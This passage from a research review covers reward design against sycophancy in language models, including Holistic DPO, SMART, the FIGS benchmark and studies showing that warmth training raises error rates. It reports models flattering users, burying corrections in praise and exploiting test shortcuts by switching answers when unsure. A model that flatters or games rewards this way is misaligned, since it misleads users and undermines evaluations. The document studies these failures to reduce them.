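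Tan and colleagues' remedy, Holistic DPO, uses three kinds of preference pairs, which reward correct first answers, refutations of misleading arguments, and acceptance of valid corrections. After this training, Llama's accuracy on safety questions under misleading arguments rose from 4.2% to 76.5%. The researchers report that it also improved receptiveness to corrections, unlike training on resistance alone. On knowledge questions, one model already accepted 98.7% of corrections before this training and had almost no room to improve, so it is more useful there to compare Holistic DPO with resistance training.

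In both kinds of DuET-PD conversation, the user's arguments come from the same list of techniques, including appeals to logic, authority, hope and fear. A model therefore can't use the style of argument to tell whether the user is right. But because the reward depends on whether the user's claim is true and not on how good the argument is, training also rewards a model for accepting a correct answer in response to an emotional appeal.

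All three two-sided tests allow another shortcut. The user is right exactly when the model's first answer was wrong, so a model could score well by switching whenever it has low confidence in its first answer, without assessing what the user said. Cases where the model and the user give different wrong answers would reveal this, but none of the tests includes them.

### SMART's reward

SMART kept acceptance of right suggestions high without training on right users. The training cases that Beigi and colleagues describe are ones in which the user makes an error or challenges a right answer without giving a reason. The method first searches through many possible chains of reasoning, exploring more branches where the model is less certain of its next step. It then trains the model on those chains with a reward for each step as well as for the final answer:

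total reward = sum of progress rewards + outcome reward.

The outcome reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The progress reward for a step is how much the step reduces entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability across answers. If a step moves the model from an even split between two answers to 90% on one of them, entropy falls from 1 bit to about 0.47, so the progress reward is about 0.53 before the researchers rescale the rewards.

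Before rescaling, the progress rewards add up to the starting entropy minus the final entropy, because the entropy after each step cancels against the entropy before the next. The total is therefore a bonus for finishing with a confident answer. As written, the formula gives the same progress reward for becoming 90% sure of the user's mistake as for becoming 90% sure of the truth. Only the outcome reward distinguishes the two, so the entropy term cannot teach the model which users to believe.

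SMART still has the best results with wrong users in Beigi and colleagues' comparison. With right users, it matched or beat step-by-step prompting on two of the three models and was 3 points behind on the third. So a model can learn to resist users' errors without also learning to reject their correct suggestions, even when no user in its training is right. Models trained with ordinary GRPO are also rewarded for right answers, yet they accepted far fewer correct suggestions. The difference could come from SMART's search, its step rewards or its extra computation, but the reason is unclear because the researchers measured acceptance only for the full method. The user in their test also said "I am not sure", which invites the model to think again, so a more insistent user might get a different response.

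### How even should the mix be?

If half the users in training are right and half are wrong, the model can't earn the most reward by always agreeing or always correcting, but it learns that users are wrong half the time. If real users are right more often, the model will correct too many of them.

Suppose 87% of claims are true, in line with Wang and colleagues' small sample, and the model's checks are 85% accurate. In balanced training, a claim that failed the check had an 85% chance of being false, so correcting it was the best response. In use, a claim that fails the check has only a 46% chance of being false, so the model would be correcting users who are more likely right than wrong. Training on the realistic mix wouldn't solve this, because always agreeing would earn an average reward of 0.74 and checking only 0.70.

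One way to avoid this is to train on equal numbers of true and false claims, have the model report how likely each claim is to be true, and adjust that probability for the users it will meet. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 87/13, or about 6.7. A claim that the model considers 15% likely to be true after balanced training rises to 54%, so the model should not contradict it. A claim at 5% rises only to 26%, so a correction is still more likely to be right. This works only if the reported probabilities are accurate, which is the purpose of the calibration rewards described earlier. It also requires an estimate of how often users are right, which will differ between subjects. Wang and colleagues expect false premises to be more common in medicine and law, where most people who ask questions know less.

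## Should the reward also score how a correction is worded?

A reply can contain the right correction and still leave the user believing a false claim. Suppose a student thinks that sunspots peak every hundred years and asks for search terms to study with. One reply might begin, "That's wrong, the cycle lasts about 11 years." Another might call the student's point fascinating, list thirty resources, and mention halfway down that a hundred years "may be an oversimplification". A reward based only on whether the reply disputes the claim would give both replies the same score. Li and colleagues would call the second reply sycophantic if its praise and hedging replace a real correction.

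A reply can also be kind without endorsing anything false, for example by telling a frustrated student that this topic confuses many people and then giving the right figure. A scorer that mistakes sympathy for agreement would penalise this reply. The seven response types described earlier separate strong challenges from soft ones, but don't indicate whether a reader would notice the challenge.

### What readers take from a correction

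*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) studied both how models word corrections and how the wording affects readers. It is an evaluation, and the researchers did not train models on its labels. They filled in exam questions with wrong answers to make false statements in five languages, then gave these to seven models. Some prompts asked directly whether a statement was true. In others, a student asked for search terms related to the statement or a professor asked for papers about it. A language model then labelled four kinds of phrase in the replies:

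- explicit refutation, such as "is false"
- indirect pushback, such as "is controversial"
- praise, such as "excellent and insightful"
- confirmation, such as "validates your finding"

When the student or professor asked for help, 65.3% of replies contained some pushback, but usually fewer than half of those contained an explicit refutation. Across all the replies to students and professors, 29.4% mixed pushback with praise or confirmation, and in most of these the praise or confirmation came first. The replies averaged 47 lines, only two or three of which contained pushback.

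To test how such replies affect readers' beliefs, the researchers recruited 300 online workers, 100 speakers each of English, German and Chinese. Each person read five model replies to false statements and rated each statement's accuracy on a five-point scale before and after reading the reply. To disguise the study's purpose, the researchers asked participants to pick out good search terms. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one type of reply: affirmation only, affirmation followed by indirect pushback, indirect pushback only, or explicit refutation.

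Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably lowered belief in the false statements. Even then, most ratings were not on the "inaccurate" side of the scale.

| Reply | English speakers' ratings of "inaccurate" after reading | German speakers' ratings of "inaccurate" after reading |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect pushback only | 28.7% | 28.6% |
| Explicit refutation | 46.7% | 43.8% |

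Among Chinese speakers, by contrast, only affirmation followed by indirect pushback had a significant effect. The researchers used different statements in each language, and the Chinese speakers were more educated on average, so language may not explain the difference.

The study gives some support to rewarding plain corrections, at least in English and German, but only about 25 people per language read each type of reply. The explicit replies also contained several refutations, while the indirect ones had at most two lines of pushback, so readers may have responded partly to the amount of pushback as well as its directness. Models rarely mixed an explicit refutation with praise, so no group read such a reply, and the results don't show whether praise weakens a clear correction.

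All the statements participants read were false. If plain wording is more persuasive, it probably does more damage when the model is wrong, so a reward for directness should depend on how well the evidence supports the correction.

### Scoring sycophancy and warmth separately

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, built a benchmark that tests for sycophancy without penalising empathy. In each of its 500 scenarios, a language model plays a user who sends five messages, adapting to the replies and pressing for a preferred answer. A judge then scores the whole conversation separately for sycophancy and for what the researchers call calibrated validation.

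Seven rules cover sycophancy. The model should resist pressure, update when it gets new evidence, form its first judgement independently, weigh evidence evenly, keep praise and blame proportionate, keep its recommendations proportionate, and state its conclusion clearly. Three more cover validation. The model should acknowledge what the user has shared, represent it accurately, and leave personal decisions to the user.

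In the paper's running example, a team lead is frustrated that a colleague missed a deadline, suspects it was deliberate, and wants help with a complaint. Nothing shows that the colleague meant to miss it. Suppose the team lead's draft says "deliberately". The replies in this table are invented, and the verdicts follow from the rules.

| Reply | Sycophancy | Validation |
|---|---|---|
| "How frustrating. He clearly did it on purpose." | Fail | Pass |
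| "How frustrating. The draft looks good! Fix the date, and maybe soften 'deliberately'." | Fail | Pass |
| "Cut 'deliberately'. A missed deadline doesn't show intent." | Pass | Fail |
| "How frustrating. But cut 'deliberately', because a missed deadline doesn't show intent." | Pass | Pass |

The second reply objects to the word but presents the objection as a minor edit. FIGS counts this as a failure of substance, not tone, under the rule about stating conclusions clearly.

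The judge works in two passes. It first scores each conversation from 1 (a pass) to 4 on each axis. It then names the broken rules but can't change the score, so several small faults don't add up to a severe one. To score sycophancy, it finds the sentence that most favours the user and checks what deleting it would change. The score is 2 if the recommendation would stay the same, 3 if the message would change, and 4 if the favoured claim is the whole point or comes back after the user pushes. For validation, the judge ignores the words of sympathy and checks whether the rest still responds to what the person shared, so a stock phrase such as "That sounds tough" isn't enough when the user has described a specific fear.

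The judge's scores agreed with the median of three annotators' scores at 0.75 for sycophancy and 0.70 for validation, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Pairs of annotators agreed at about 0.60, but this comparison favours the judge because a median is steadier than any one person's score. On a separate set labelled by one person, the judge's figures were 0.63 and 0.66.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight models with an ordinary system prompt and with one that told the model to put accuracy first. They also tested four of the models with a prompt that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth. Each cell gives the share of sycophancy scenarios the model failed, then the share of validation scenarios it failed.

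| Model | Ordinary prompt | Accuracy prompt | Prompt for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% / 5.5% | 7.4% / 41.8% | 24.9% / 0.9% |
| GLM 5.3 | 55.1% / 5.5% | 16.2% / 8.2% | 28.2% / 0.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.3% / 5.5% | 7.4% / 10.0% | 18.7% / 1.8% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 27.4% / 0.9% | 3.1% / 15.5% | 8.2% / 0.0% |

The accuracy prompt greatly reduced sycophancy in all eight models, but validation failures rose in all eight, with a statistically significant increase in five. Someone who measured only sycophancy would see a large improvement and miss the increase in validation failures. Someone who measured only first replies would miss 94% of the sycophancy failures, which came later in the conversation.

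The prompt for both looks like a good compromise, but the researchers tuned it against their own rules. It also worked less well when users had shared something personal. On the 110 scenarios designed to test validation, it cut Gemini's sycophancy from 65.5% to 47.3%, but GLM's and DeepSeek's fell by less than 3 points and GPT-6-Astra's stayed at 14.5%. The accuracy prompt reduced sycophancy much further on the same scenarios, so combining honesty with sympathy is harder than the table suggests.

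Training a model against a score that treats warmth as sycophancy would push it towards coldness, whether or not its corrections became more accurate. In a further experiment, Pulipaka and colleagues had a model write 200 replies with no sympathy, no hedging and frequent challenges to the user's assumptions. ELEPHANT, the benchmark for other kinds of sycophancy mentioned earlier, flagged only 2.5% of them for emotional validation and none for indirectness, but 56.5% failed the FIGS validation test. ELEPHANT's validation scorer flagged all of a separate set of 50 warm replies that reached the right conclusion.

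### Training for warmth can change the answers

Rewarding warmth has its own risks. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to sound warmer without changing their content. They then fine-tuned five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies, using supervised training with no reward.

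Error rates on questions of general knowledge, common misconceptions, disinformation and medicine rose by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. The training replies were meant to change only the tone and keep the original facts, but the models apparently learned from them to change their answers too.

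Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations:

- **Lost ability.** The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and refused harmful requests about as often. The exception was the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge.
- **Shorter replies.** Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length still left an increase of 7.0 points.
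- **Fine-tuning itself.** Three of the models also trained on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Their error rates changed by anything from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall.
- **The training method.** Asking for warmth in a system prompt, without fine-tuning, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

The cold version is the most useful control because it uses the same conversations and rewriting process but a different tone. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute the conclusion in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on a larger set of similar conversations and found that the original replies did at least as much damage as the warm ones. For example, Llama's accuracy on questions about common misconceptions fell from 74% to 65% with either version.

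These results may be compatible. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control only on models with at least 32 billion parameters, and small models may lose more from any fine-tuning. Shi and colleagues did not train on a cold version. The evidence that warmth itself causes errors is therefore fairly good for larger models but weak for small ones.

Shi and colleagues also had some success matching tone to the task, using a firm tone for prompts that invite sycophancy and a warm one for emotional support. This raised Llama's rate of non-sycophantic answers from 3.7% to 9.6%, so about nine in ten answers were still sycophantic. A uniformly warm version of the same data left the rate at 3.7%.

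Their one experiment with a reward is closer to the question here. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a reward centred on empathy, plus terms for length and quality. Empathy rose, but factual recall and honesty fell, and resistance to sycophancy fell slightly. They did only one run, which they call preliminary. Both groups suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, but neither tried it.

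### One score or separate scores

A developer who wants corrections to be both accurate and well worded can have a judge give one overall score, or score substance and tone separately and combine the results. None of these studies compared the two designs in training.

The argument for a single mark is that a reply's effect depends on how its parts work together. Separate scorers for accuracy and tone could both give high marks to a correction buried in praise, because the reply contains the right fact and is kind. A judge that considers the whole reply can assess what the user would believe after reading it. But a single mark also lets a model make up for weak substance with charm, much as the supportive rubrics described earlier rewarded validation. If the average mark rises during training, the developer can't tell which quality improved.

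Separate scores make that trade visible if judges can tell warmth from endorsement. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026), which trains models on a simulated user's emotional reactions, offers some evidence that they can. Of 52 warm replies that also named the user's fault, its judges labelled only 7 as endorsement.

The developer must then choose how to combine the scores. One option is the harmonic mean. *PERM* (2026) uses it in training to combine three measures of empathy so that one low score pulls down the total. The next table uses invented scores for substance and tone to compare the harmonic mean with an ordinary average and a formula in which tone counts only in proportion to substance.

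| Reply | Substance | Tone | Average | Harmonic mean | Substance × (0.8 + 0.2 × tone) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and kind correction | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Clear but cold correction | 1 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.84 |
| Correction buried in praise | 0.4 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Warm endorsement | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Blunt but wrong correction | 0 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

The average gives half marks to a reply that warmly endorses a false claim. The harmonic mean fixes that, but it penalizes coldness as heavily as poor substance, so the buried correction still scores higher than the clear, cold one. The last formula reverses that order. It also works better under GRPO when every reply in a group is wrong, because all the replies score 0 and the model learns nothing from them, whereas the average would reinforce the kindest one.

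Even this formula can give tone too much influence under standard GRPO. When all the replies in a group are equally right, only their tone scores differ, so training will reinforce any bias toward flattery in the tone scorer, even if tone has a small weight. Dr. GRPO would keep this effect small.

The buried correction scores badly in the last column only because its substance score includes clarity. If the scorer only checked whether the right fact appeared somewhere in the reply, the reply would get 1 for substance and tie with the best one. The substance score should therefore include clarity, as it does in FIGS.

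However, clarity should not earn points on its own. A bonus for phrases such as "that is false" would reward a model for disputing true claims or replacing one wrong answer with another. The model should get the bonus only when its verdict is right, and a plain "Yes, that's correct" should qualify when the user is right. A penalty for indirect phrases could also punish accurate wording. *Pushback in a Haystack* counts "is contested" as indirect pushback, which makes sense for wrong exam answers, but the phrase is accurate when experts do dispute a claim. The paper's labelling model also agreed with people less on indirect phrases (0.55 to 0.69) than on explicit ones (0.75 to 0.86).

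The tone score needs limits as well. If it rewards sympathy in every reply, the model will learn to offer sympathy even to users who only asked a factual question about sunspots. A reply should get full marks for tone when the user has shared nothing that calls for acknowledgement.

Pulipaka and colleagues advise against using their own judge as a reward, because a model would learn to follow the rules as that judge applies them. A developer could train with a different judge and keep FIGS for testing. It would also be worth testing whether clearer wording moves people towards the truth, by asking them to rate true and false claims before and after they read the trained model's replies.
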